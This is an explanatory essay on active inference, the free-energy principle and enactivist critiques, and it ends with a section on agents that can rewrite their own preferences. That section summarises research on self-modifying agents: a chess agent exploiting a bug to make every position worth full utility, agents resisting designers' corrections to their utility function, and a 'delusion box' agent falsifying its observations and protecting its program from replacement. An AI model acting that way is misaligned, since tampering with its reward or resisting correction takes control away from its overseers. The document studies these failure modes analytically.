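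The agent also generalises poorly, because it doesn't represent space. After seeing the ball bounce off one part of a wall, it can't predict a bounce off the next part, so it has to observe every transition it will need. Friston and colleagues say that it probably couldn't learn chess, because checkmate ends the game and the method looks for routes that never end. They also had to find by trial and error how much experience the agent needed. The paper describes one game and doesn't compare the method with any other, so it shows that a model can assemble itself this way, but not that the method is particularly good.

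### AXIOM and its ten games

AXIOM, an agent from a team at the company VERSES (*AXIOM*, 2025), starts with more knowledge and generalises better. It assumes that the world consists of objects with positions, shapes and colours, which move in simple ways and sometimes affect each other. Four expanding sets of components sort pixels into objects, objects into types, movements into patterns such as falling or bouncing, and interactions into patterns that also predict reward.

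AXIOM uses the same test to grow each set. It calculates how well every existing component explains a new piece of data, and adds a new component if even the best one scores below a threshold that depends on how well an empty component would do. This is much like filling a spare slot, except that AXIOM creates the slot only when it's needed. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging its interaction components, and keeps the mergers that lower expected free energy. For example, after losing several balls at different points along the bottom of the screen, it can merge these events into a general expectation that a ball reaching the bottom brings a penalty.

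The team compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning agents that learn from relatively little data. Each played ten simple games for 10,000 steps. The table gives each agent's total reward, averaged over ten runs, and includes results for AXIOM without merging and without information gain.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information gain |
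|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

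AXIOM had the highest average score of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. It had the lowest average in Cross and Drive, although the team describes it as equal or better in every game. Its scores in Cross varied a lot between runs. Its advantage in Gold and Hunt is very large, but most of it disappears without merging, so merging matters at least as much as growth in those games.

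Information gain was less useful. Removing it raised the average in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The team thinks it drew AXIOM towards informative situations that carried penalties. Seeking information clearly helped in the three-ball simulation, but there the agent had no preference against wrong answers while it was exploring. AXIOM's penalties count from the first step, and 10,000 steps may be too few for what it learns to make up for them.

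The team also changed the colours of objects halfway through a game. AXIOM added new types for the recoloured objects, did slightly worse while it relearned how they behaved, and then recovered. It responded to something outside its model by extending the model, which is the kind of escape that Rutar and colleagues asked for. But it also split one category into two by treating a recoloured object as a new kind of thing, a failure that their proof doesn't cover.

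Each set of components has a maximum size, so the pigeonhole proof still applies to AXIOM. That matters little as long as AXIOM stays below the maximum, and any physical agent has some maximum. A more serious limit is that AXIOM can learn new types of object and new patterns of movement, but not new kinds of explanation. It would presumably struggle in a game where a hidden timer controlled the ball, because it explains changes by an object's own state, the nearest other object and the agent's action. The team says it engineered these core assumptions by hand and hopes future versions will discover them from data.

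### New hypotheses and old preferences

Adding a hypothesis can change what an agent does without changing its preferences. Suppose the hungry animal's preferences give probability 0.5 to being fed, 0.02 to going unfed and 0.0001 to being injured. The surprisals of these outcomes are then 0.69, 3.91 and 9.21 nats, and the animal chooses the action with the lower expected surprisal. If it is sure that the smell means food, the expected surprisal is 0.69 for approaching and 3.91 for leaving, so it approaches. Now it learns about traps, and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the smell coming from one. Ignoring information gain, the expected surprisal of approaching rises to 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 9.21 = 4.10, so it leaves. Its preferences haven't changed, though someone watching might think it had lost its appetite.

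The separation is clean here because a trap is a new hidden cause of an outcome the animal already disliked. But the first time someone tastes chocolate, their model may need a new outcome, and their preferences must then give it some probability. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, at least one of the old ones must change. This problem doesn't arise in any of the simulations, because their designers fix the outcomes that matter, such as correct and incorrect feedback or reward and penalty.

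Mathematically, an agent could apply model reduction to its preferences, which Friston and colleagues store as counts, like the other parts of the model. Suppose an animal's preferences have counts of 8 for being fed and 2 for going unfed, and over ten nights it eats only twice. If it treated these preferences as a hypothesis about what happens, the formula would favour swapping the two counts, by 4.09 nats (odds of about 60 to 1), and the animal would come to prefer hunger. A theory that let agents revise their preferences this way would need some other way to judge the changes.

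The researchers don't let their agents set their own preferences. Smith and colleagues treat an organism's expectations of food, water and shelter as fixed, and they specify their agent's preferences about correct answers. In the three-ball simulation, the preferences change during the game, but the agent doesn't choose or learn the new ones. The arcade agent and AXIOM take their rewards and penalties from the game.

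Preferences stay fixed in these systems, but they can influence which hypotheses the systems keep. The arcade agent throws away states that don't connect to a reward, and so needs only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 possible transitions. Friston and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bike without learning all the ways to fall over. Discarding these states makes the agent efficient, but if the game began to reward the outer targets instead of the central ones, the agent might already have discarded some of the routes it would then need.

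## The objection that living things change what counts as surviving

The arcade agent's designers wrote the score that measures how well it plays. Under the free-energy principle, a moth needs no such score, because the states it is usually in already define the states it should stay in. Some philosophers and biologists think this is wrong in principle, because living things change their own requirements for staying alive, so no fixed set of likely states can define their survival.

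The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes this case at length in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). On her reading of the free-energy principle, a living system survives by maintaining the same "most likely" pattern of activity. That description fits a pendulum, which keeps returning to the same position. Nave thinks it misses what distinguishes organisms, which have to keep rebuilding the parts that keep them alive.

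### The control room and the bacterium

Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the voltage on power lines at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and bad weather, and when demand jumps it can order a power station to release stored water. It also runs on electricity, so if it failed for long enough it would shut itself down. If surviving meant only keeping to one likely state, the control centre would count as surviving.

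The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby would have accepted this. He thought that a pendulum coming to rest "selects" its equilibrium, and that living things do the same in a more complicated way. Nave argues that anyone who equates agency with this kind of stability must either treat talk of goals as a convenient fiction or credit pendulums with goals too.

She thinks the real difference shows when the power goes off. The centre's transistors and copper wires stay intact, and it can start running again when the supply returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane fall apart unless its metabolism keeps replacing them, and its metabolism can't run without them. Enactivists, who explain the mind by how organisms keep themselves alive, call this precariousness, meaning that each part would run down without the activity of the others.

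Nave points out that a loop of processes that need each other isn't enough to make something alive, because rain, rivers and evaporation also form one. She relies instead on the closure of constraints, an idea from theoretical biology. *What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) describes it as a circle in which each constraint channels a process that maintains the next constraint.

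1. The membrane stops molecules from drifting away, which keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close together.
2. The enzymes steer chemical reactions towards making fatty molecules that would otherwise form far too slowly.
3. The fatty molecules replace those that the membrane has lost.

The membrane and the enzymes are constraints because they channel processes without being the raw material for them. Each exists only because the other has been working. The control centre has no similar relationship, because keeping the voltage steady doesn't make copper.

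Precariousness may be partly a matter of how fast things decay. Copper corrodes eventually, and laboratories revive bacteria after decades in a freezer, where both decay and repair almost stop. Closure of constraints separates bacteria from copper more clearly than precariousness does.

But it doesn't show that a fixed distribution misdescribes the bacterium. Suppose the cell loses 1% of its membrane every hour and makes exactly as much. It eventually replaces every molecule, but the amount of membrane stays the same, so a steady-state density describes that amount well. If the cell stopped making membrane, less than half would be left after three days, which would be very improbable under the same density. Nave can fairly object that the density doesn't explain what does the rebuilding. To show that the density misdescribes survival, she needs examples of organisms that change as well as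 rebuild themselves.

### Histories and unlisted possibilities

In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) call a process historical if it alters what is possible for a system, for example by adding variables or changing the laws that govern it. Forming a habit, acquiring immunity and recovering from an injury are examples. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a steady state leaves no room for such changes.

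They think the conflict already arises whenever an organism adapts, because an organism heading towards death has to change its own dynamics to avoid it and so can't remain in a steady state. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. When a mouse starts to shiver, a scientist can add shivering to her list of variables, and one steady state can cover both conditions, as it did for the mouse with a fever.

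Di Paolo and colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that it would make everything we do statistically routine. Someone who learns to drive, or who loses interest in an old hobby, isn't returning to a condition with a settled long-run frequency. The scientist could add driving to her list too, and can keep extending the list for as long as she knows what to add.

Theoretical biologists including Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman deny that a biologist could always know all the possibilities in advance. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew. A biologist studying those early feathers could have measured their length, weight and warmth without ever considering lift. Montévil and Chollat-Namy distinguish this from ordinary unpredictability. When we roll a die, we know the six possible results but not which one will come up. In biology,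 they argue, we can list some of the future possibilities but never all of them.

Physicists also work with spaces of possible states that grow. When a container exchanges gas with its surroundings, the number of molecules changes, and each new molecule adds variables for its position and speed. Chollat-Namy and Montévil reply that these variables are of the same kind as the old ones, so one mathematical description can cover them all in advance. Flight is a different kind of variable from feather length, because it depends on wings, muscles, air and food in the trees, each of which mattered differently before flight existed.

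### The premise that does the work

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. On the free-energy principle, a living thing survives by keeping to outcomes that are probable under a model.
2. A model can give probabilities only to outcomes in its set of possibilities, and the principle takes that set as given.
3. Living things acquire possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand.
4. Some of these new possibilities change what the living thing needs in order to survive.
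5. So no model that anyone could have written beforehand defines survival for it.

The objection depends mostly on the claim that nobody could have made the list. Without that claim, a modeller could answer every example of change by adding variables, as with the shivering mouse. Precariousness and the closure of constraints explain why survival matters to a bacterium and not to a control room. That is a separate question, and the objection uses neither idea as a premise.

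One way to resist the critics' claim about lists is to describe everything in terms of particles. A complete list of possible arrangements of atoms already contains every flying dinosaur, so at that level evolution never adds a possibility. But such a list doesn't identify which arrangements count as flying or being alive. Active inference needs outcomes that an agent can observe and prefer, and the critics' claim is much more plausible at the level of those outcomes.

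The other way comes from statistics. A non-parametric model, like the duck-watcher's, can cover the unforeseen by reserving some probability for a kind of thing that hasn't appeared in its data. But it gives no way to tell in advance whether that thing would be good or bad for the animal. An animal could be born with a general liking for novelty, but it couldn't prefer a long glide to a short one until something in its model represented gliding.

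The history of life gives good reasons to believe the claim about lists, but nobody has proved it, and Di Paolo and colleagues say they aren't offering an impossibility proof.

New possibilities also do not necessarily create new needs, because many are only new ways to meet old ones. The first flying dinosaurs needed food and oxygen just as their ancestors did. But flight can add a need. A torn wing can kill a bird that catches all its food in the air, whereas it would have been a nuisance to an animal that used its feathers only for warmth. The rest of the bird's body now depends on the wing, so the bird has to keep it intact to survive.

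This suggests that the critics also have a fixed standard, that the circle of constraints must keep going. Di Paolo and colleagues distinguish an organism's structure, its actual parts, from its organisation, the pattern of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. A dog's structure changes as it ages, but its organisation persists until it dies. They also point out that being alive in this sense is all-or-nothing, so an organism can't regulate it the way it regulates temperature. "Stay alive" can therefore remain the rule for every organism while the states that satisfy it change completely. But a prior preference needs particular outcomes, such as a temperature or glucose level, and the rule doesn't supply them.

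### From silkworm to moth

Metamorphosis looks like an ideal case for the critics, and Di Paolo and colleagues include it among their examples of historical change. A silkworm eats mulberry leaves for about a month. Inside the cocoon, much of its body breaks down and a new one forms. The adult moth doesn't eat. It lives off its reserves, usually for a week or two, while it mates and lays eggs. An empty gut that would mean starvation for the silkworm is normal for the moth.

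Suppose a silkworm has food in its gut 95% of the time for 28 days, and 1% of the time for the remaining 22 days of its life. Over its whole life, the probability that its gut contains food is 0.54. Under that single distribution, an empty gut is only 0.15 nats more surprising than a full one, so a starving silkworm would hardly seem to be in danger.

Adding a variable for the stage of life fixes this. An empty gut is then 2.9 nats more surprising than a full one for a silkworm, and 4.6 nats less surprising for a moth. This is the reply that slow change is just a higher level of the same model. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, already argued that an organism's boundary need not be unique or stationary, and Di Paolo and colleagues attribute to him the idea that a whole life cycle is a strategy for minimising free energy.

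It is less clear whether the steady state belongs to the individual or to its lineage. A single moth goes through each stage once and then dies, so its stages have no long-run frequencies. A lineage of silk moths does have them, because moths keep laying eggs that hatch. The steady-state distribution therefore belongs to the lineage, and an individual moth can at most inherit a schedule of stages that fits it.

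With that correction, the reply works for silk moths. It also allows what is good for the animal to change, and not just its behaviour, since eating stops being good for it. But the rule that assigns a standard to each stage stays the same from egg to moth, and many earlier generations have followed it. Metamorphosis is therefore evidence against a single fixed set of good states, but it is compatible with a fixed schedule of them.

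The moth is a slightly awkward case for Nave too. She argues that only systems with closure of constraints have their own existence as the goal of what they do. An adult silk moth still repairs its cells, but it never eats, and it uses its reserves to produce offspring it won't live to see. Explaining why that counts as success requires a theory that covers more than the individual's own upkeep.

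### Fixed rules with unforeseen results

A new skill is a harder test because it isn't part of any inherited schedule. Di Paolo and colleagues describe how a potter learns, by working with different kinds of clay, to tell when a piece is ready for shaping. Before she took up pottery, she had no standard of well-prepared clay to meet or fail, and she could acquire one even if none of her ancestors had made pots.

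A higher level could still cover the case if it contained a procedure instead of a schedule. Consider the rule "come to care about what the skilled people around you care about". It is short, and natural selection could plausibly have favoured something like it. Yet nobody could list everything this fixed rule might lead people to care about, since that depends on crafts that don't exist yet.

This weakens the critics' argument considerably, but it doesn't show that the model can stay fixed. The potter's model needs new outcomes, as it would after a first taste of chocolate, and her preferences have to expand to cover them. On this version of the reply, her standards change and only the rule for changing them stays the same.

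Chollat-Namy and Montévil think appeals to a higher level lead to a regress. Their example is a theory of psychedelic drugs that Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston published in 2019. On that theory, the drugs lower the precision of high-level beliefs, so prediction errors can revise them more easily. Brain activity becomes more disordered for a while, which appears to "temporarily breach the free energy principle". Carhart-Harris and Friston answer that the brain then reduces free energy at a higher level, by selecting or simplifying its models.

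Chollat-Namy and Montévil object that the higher level permits exploration only where it expects something worth learning. It would eventually shut out the unexpected too, unless a still higher level loosened it, and that level would need another above it, without end. The original puzzle is weaker than they suggest, because disordered brain activity is not the same as improbable sensations. The regress could also stop at an evolved rule that doesn't change during the animal's life. But then this rule would have to allow every change of standard at the lower levels, so the norms would still be fixed at the top.

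They would rather do without the top level. On their account, cells multiply and move unless something restrains them, so an organism explores as soon as its constraints loosen. That could explain where new behaviour comes from, but not which new behaviour is worth keeping, since a tumour is also made of cells that multiply without restraint. They count a novelty as useful if it comes to contribute to the closure of constraints. That test is reasonable, but it is also a standard that stays fixed while everything under it changes.

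### Doing without the steady state

Much of the critics' argument is about steady states, and Di Paolo and colleagues allow that a version of the principle without steady states might change the situation. The path formulation is such a version. It assigns probabilities to whole histories, and it applies equally well to a single silk moth and a mayfly.

Ramstead (2022) makes a similar point in *One person's modus ponens*, a comment on a paper by Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems lack Markov blankets and so fall outside the principle. He says they are largely right about the limits of the steady-state formulation, but that it is only one of several. He also says the principle doesn't require a system to explore every state open to it, and that it is enough for the system to keep returning to a characteristic range.

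Describing an animal by its paths allows almost anything about it to change, but the description contains no norm, since an animal that dies can be following its most probable path. Someone also has to choose beforehand which variables the paths run through, so the problem of the missing list returns. In an interview quoted in *The Physics of Survival*, Ramstead says that "if you exist, you're inexorably drawn to the set of dynamics" that the principle describes. If so, nothing that exists can do badly by the principle's own standard, so it is hard to see how that standard could be one of survival.

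His comment on Raja and colleagues comes closer to the critics' concern when he discusses set points, the values that a body regulates towards. He thinks most biological processes serve to maintain them. Set points drift and bodies adjust them, but in his view this only means that a model needs "additional structure" for how they are set. A set point is a norm in the relevant sense, so his reply lets norms change. How much they can change depends on the additional structure, which the comment doesn't specify. A fixed rule would account for fevers and silk moths. To account for the potter, the structure would have to allow set points on scales that her body didn't previously measure.

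In response to the point about rebuilding, Ramstead also suggests that the "soft" blankets used in recent proofs, which don't completely seal a system off, could accommodate things whose material is constantly being replaced, such as candle flames. Nave could accept this and keep her objection, because a blanket that fits flames as well as cells doesn't answer it.

### Whether each side needs the other

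Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese hold that enactivism and the free-energy principle need each other. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, Kirchhoff and Froese share the worry about candle flames and propose using the enactive ideas of autonomy and adaptivity to limit what the principle covers. Kiverstein argues that the principle, in turn, shows how a living system could sustain its own closure in precarious conditions. Enactivism would then explain why anything matters to an organism, and the principle would supply the mathematics.

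Habits are a good test case, because enactivists think a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself much as a cell does. A smoker's habit creates the craving that the next cigarette relieves. It also sets its own standard, by which a morning without cigarettes goes badly even though it is good for her lungs. The smoker's own activity has produced this new norm, which follows no inherited schedule and does not help her survive.

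Active inference can represent the smoker before and after, with an earlier model that has no strong preference about cigarettes and a later one that does. Combining the approaches therefore allows norms to change, but the explanation for the change comes from the enactive half, and the mathematical half only records it. Di Paolo and colleagues make a related objection to the idea that an organism moves between temporary steady states that nobody fixed in advance. They ask what triggers the move, how long it lasts and which norms apply in the meantime, since nothing guarantees that free energy goes down during the transition. For the smoker, the transition is the first few weeks, when cigarettes still taste unpleasant and she doesn't yet need them.

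## Which model judges a change to the model

The smoker came to want cigarettes as an unintended result of smoking. But an agent might foresee such a change and decide whether to make it. If it had a drug, an implant or access to its own code, it could choose to replace its prior preferences. It could judge the result by its current model or by the one it would have afterwards.

### A forager that can change what it wants

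In an invented example, a forager ends each day either fed or hungry. Its current model, A, gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1. Foraging succeeds on 80% of days, so a day of foraging has an average surprise under A of 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54 nats.

The forager can replace model A with model B, which assigns a probability of 0.99 to "hungry" and 0.01 to "fed". Before it chooses whether to switch, the forager knows that under B, foraging would average 3.69 nats of surprise a day and staying put only 0.01, so it would stay put and eventually starve.

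| Average surprise per day | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A and forage | 0.54 | 3.69 |
| Switch to B and stay put | 2.30 | 0.01 |

There are at least three rules it could follow.

1. **The present-model rule** scores every option by the model the forager has now. Keeping A costs 0.54 nats a day and switching costs 2.30, so it keeps A.
2. **The successor rule** scores each option by the model the forager would have after choosing it. Keeping A still costs 0.54, but switching costs 0.01, so it switches.
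3. **The track-record rule** picks the model that makes past observations more probable. If the forager ate on 8 of the last 10 days, A leads by 31.4 nats. If it went hungry on all ten, B leads by 22.9.

Under the present-model rule, the forager keeps wanting food even when food is scarce. If foraging succeeded on only one day in a hundred, keeping A would still score slightly better than switching. Even a well-fed forager switches under the successor rule, because it can make sure of going hungry more easily than it can make sure of eating.

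The track-record rule can teach an agent to prefer hunger, as model reduction can when applied to preferences. Each meal favours A by 4.5 nats and each hungry day favours B by 2.3, so B eventually overtakes A if the forager eats on fewer than about one day in three. A forager that found food on three days in ten would end up giving up those three meals. Even the forager that ate on 8 days out of 10 would switch to B after 14 hungry days in a row.

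### Why comparing evidence stops working

Comparing models by their evidence is sound as long as the data are fixed. Ten days, each "fed" or "hungry", can form 1,024 different sequences, and each model's probabilities for those sequences add up to 1. A model can make one sequence more probable only by making others less probable. If it gave a high probability to the sequence that occurred, it would have scored worse on almost any other sequence, and its rivals are scored on the same data.

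The comparison fails when the choice of model also affects the data. With model A, the forager goes out and eats on about eight days in ten, while with model B it stays put and goes hungry on all ten. Each model has the higher log evidence on the data it tends to produce, A by 31.4 nats and B by 22.9. The successor rule compares A's surprise on A's data, 5.4 nats over ten days, with B's surprise on B's data, 0.1 nats. The difference of 5.3 nats is not a difference in log evidence, because the two surprises are measured on different data.

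Switching models can also produce the evidence that seems to justify the switch. Suppose a head injury gave the forager model B. The forager would then stay put, and every hungry day would add 2.3 nats in B's favour. After two weeks, the switch would pass the track-record rule even though an injury caused it.

A deeper problem remains even when the data are fixed. A and B can agree about how the world works, both forecasting that foraging succeeds 80% of the time and that staying put never does. If we score them on those forecasts, given what the forager did each day, they assign the same probability to any sequence of outcomes. The 31.4-nat advantage came entirely from treating preferences as predictions, and a record of meals can't show whether the forager should want food.

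### Which rule does active inference imply?

If the agent can plan the switch as an action, the standard planning scheme implies the present-model rule, because expected free energy scores outcomes by the preferences the agent has when it plans. If the forager has nothing left to learn, its expected free energy per day is 0.54 nats for keeping A and 2.30 nats for switching.

But this answer depends on holding those preferences fixed for the whole policy. A modeller could instead let them change over time and score each future day by the forager's preferences on that day. The same formula would then give the successor rule. The instruction to "minimise surprise" doesn't determine which choice to make, because it doesn't specify a model.

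An agent can learn by a different rule from the one it plans by, and the two can conflict. When it stores its preferences as counts and adds whatever it observes to them, its learning follows something close to the track-record rule. Suppose the forager with model A foresees a famine and knows that 14 hungry days would leave it preferring hunger. That would be a bad outcome judged by A, so the forager would want to stop its preferences from changing. It would therefore choose the infinitely precise hyperprior that theorists otherwise have to build in.

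### Proofs about agents that can change their goals

Computer scientists have studied this choice using utility functions instead of preferences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Utility is always between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later utility by a factor γ per step. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

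A hedonistic agent follows the successor rule, scoring each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting a function that always returns 1 is optimal for this agent, because it gives the maximum possible total of 1/(1−γ). In their example, an agent built to play chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its own utility function, and it uses the bug to make every position worth 1.

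An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now whatever changes it makes to itself. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself. An ignorant forager would expect to keep foraging after adopting B, so it would score both options at 0.54 nats and might switch by accident.

A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how it would act after a change. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The chess player would predict that it would stop trying to win if every position satisfied it, so it wouldn't submit the command.

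Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents optimise the same quantity that the theorem measures. The comparison is more informative than the theorem alone because it shows that the agent needs foresight as well as its present standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

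These results carry over to active inference, except that prior preferences are probabilities that must add up to 1, so no model can give every outcome a probability of 1. A forager that didn't mind whether it ate would give each outcome 0.5 and have a surprise of 0.69 nats every day, which is worse than its current 0.54. Under the successor rule, it would therefore choose one outcome it could guarantee and want only that, rather than become indifferent. A forager with model B would refuse a meal that somebody brought to it, whereas the chess player that values every position equally might still play a decent game by chance or habit.

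Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers the utility it expects.

The theorem also assumes that a self-modification affects the world only through the actions that follow from it. That seems reasonable for a chess program, but less so for an animal, because wanting something can affect the body. Suppose a person with insomnia has a model that assigns probability 0.9 to sleeping and 0.1 to lying awake. Wanting to sleep so much keeps her awake on half of all nights, so her average surprise is 1.20 nats. If caring less would let her sleep on 80% of nights, her average surprise under her present model would fall to 0.54 nats.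 Under the present-model rule, she should then care less. Following this rule is therefore different from keeping one's preferences fixed, because replacing the present model can reduce average surprise as measured by that same model.

### The delusion box

Keeping the same preferences doesn't help much if the agent can falsify its observations. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't stop the chess player from tampering with the chess program to make it report a high reward.

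Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, and ask which of four idealised agents would use it. Their prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, is the closest of the four to an agent that only avoids surprise.

They argue that this agent will use the box, in three steps.

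1. An agent makes more mistakes while learning about a world it initially considered less probable.
2. The agent considers it more probable that it is in some world with a delusion box than that it is in the one particular world it actually inhabits. It therefore makes fewer mistakes in learning that it has a box than it would in learning how everything else works.
3. Once it believes it has a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, and has no more prediction errors.

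Their knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it wrote itself.

In a second version, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. The prediction-seeking agent now has a reason to protect its program, since a replacement that didn't use the box would make many more prediction errors. It would behave much like an agent that only wants to survive, except that by using the box it has stopped observing the real world. To notice threats, it would have to observe the world again and accept some prediction errors. Ring and Orseau think it might well prefer the box.

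An active inference agent seeks both particular outcomes and information, so it falls somewhere between the two. Suppose the forager keeps model A but gets a box that shows "fed" every evening. Under A, using the box scores 0.11 nats a day and foraging scores 0.54, where lower is better, so the forager would choose the box under the present-model rule. If each day's result fully revealed some hidden fact about where food was, foraging would gain 0.50 nats of information and score 0.04, which is better than the box. Once the forager had learned everything it could, foraging would go back to 0.54 and the forager would turn on the box.

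Defining preferences over hidden states instead of observations protects the forager better. A forager that wants to be fed, and knows that it has turned on the box, can infer that it is still hungry. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) reports that modellers use both kinds of preference, and uses preferences over states in its own experiments. But preferences over states protect the forager only from the box, and it could still switch to a model in which being hungry is the preferred state.

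### An agent that keeps refitting its standard

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built reinforcement learning agents that come close to following the successor rule. Their only reward is low surprise, under a model that they continually refit to their own experience. At each step, the agent

1. observes a new state and receives as its reward the log probability of that state, under a distribution fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode;
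2. refits the distribution to include the new state;
3. chooses its next action from the state, the distribution's parameters and the number of steps so far.

Because the agent takes the parameters into account, it can learn to change the distribution as well as conform to it. Berseth and colleagues intend the agent to seek states that are already probable, and also states that will make its future states more probable. Unlike the forager, though, the agent can only adopt a standard that fits its own history.

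This simple objective worked well in several games and simulations. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving, and an agent that does nothing soon has a full and untidy board. After 3,000 epochs, the surprise-minimising agent did not lose and performed as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents with the same objective learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. In a physics simulation, they learned to brace a humanoid robot at the edge of a cliff and to keep it on a pedestal while objects hit it. By contrast, agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff.

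Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because doing nothing in them leads to surprises. They checked this by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In one Doom scenario, minimising surprise lowered this entropy by 43.1 compared with acting at random, while seeking novelty left it almost unchanged. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered it by only 2.9, and seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent acts.

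Looking further ahead can help such an agent. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors that changed position every episode. With a bonus for exploring, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later. Without the bonus, it didn't explore well enough to reach the room.

Planning further ahead makes the forager's choice worse. Suppose it refits its model every day, starting from 8 meals in 10 days. If it stays put, its surprise is 1.61 nats on the first hungry day and 1.30 on the second, and keeps falling as hunger becomes normal. Foraging produces about 0.5 nats of surprise a day throughout. Staying put has the higher total at first, but the total for foraging overtakes it after about a month. If the forager could survive that long without food, it would keep foraging if it planned a week ahead, but would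 stay put and go hungry if it planned two months ahead.

The agents that Berseth and colleagues tested are partly protected from this because their distribution resets each episode, so their standard can't drift for long. The researchers leave minimising surprise over one long life to future work. They also gave the Tetris agent a goal by starting its distribution from a board with a checkerboard pattern, which the agent then tried to reproduce. The starting board works like a prior preference that the agent's own experience can eventually outweigh.

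### Learning to like what happens

Active inference agents can learn preferences in a similar way. Sajid and colleagues gave their frozen-lake agent equal initial preferences for every outcome and let it strengthen its preference for whatever it observed. In one set of simulations, the agent came across a hole first. It couldn't leave after falling in, so it kept observing the hole and came to prefer holes. In another, it repeatedly reached the goal and came to prefer that.

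When the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They count this as a success because the agent learned a way of behaving and kept to it. But the agent could hardly fail by that standard, since a preference for either holes or goals would meet it, and which one the agent learned depended on what happened to it early on.

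Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tested a method called Pepper in larger environments. They trained the agent's model of the world, then froze it so that any later change in behaviour had to come from the agent's preferences. In each of 50 episodes, the agent planned using its current preferences, then updated them from what it had observed. The experiment used ten random seeds.

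On a 16 × 16 frozen lake that never changed, agents that learned preferences over hidden states grew more confident in those preferences and kept to a small area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they explored less and went directly to one of two preferred places, whatever the map looked like.

The clearest failure came in a simulated three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agents had no initial preference for a dull view, but they learned to prefer looking at the walls. One that started next to a wall stayed there, in a situation very like the dark room. Sajid and colleagues attribute the learned preference to how quickly observations of walls built up, the small number of possible scenes, and a world model good enough to predict them.

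These agents never choose their preferences. When a Pepper agent plans an episode, it doesn't take into account that what it sees will change what it wants, so in this respect it resembles the ignorant agent. The present-model rule can protect only preferences that an agent already has, and this agent started with equal preferences for all outcomes. Even with foresight and the present-model rule, it would have had no reason at the start to object to becoming an agent that stares at walls.

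Sajid and colleagues warn that removing the reward also removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent, so they consider Pepper unsuitable for applications such as autonomous vehicles.

An agent can avoid some of these problems by learning preferences from an expert. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes a method. The agent's choices don't affect the expert's past behaviour, so comparing models by their evidence is sound again, with each model now a hypothesis about what the expert wants. But outcomes alone can be misleading, because they also depend on what the expert was able to achieve. An expert forager that wanted to eat every day but managed it on 8 days in 10 might appear to want an occasional day without food.

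*Prior preferences in active inference agents* lists the gradual learning of preferences in different environments as a topic for future research. Deliberately rewriting preferences is a harder problem because the agent needs both a way to make the change and a rule for judging it.

### Aligning an agent with someone else's model

If an agent's preferences are part of its world model, then learning that model also means learning what the agent wants. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) bases a proposal for AI alignment on this idea. An artificial agent would infer people's world models, including the preferences in them, and then act to fulfil those preferences.

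They define a person's well-being at time t as the log evidence for that person's model:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

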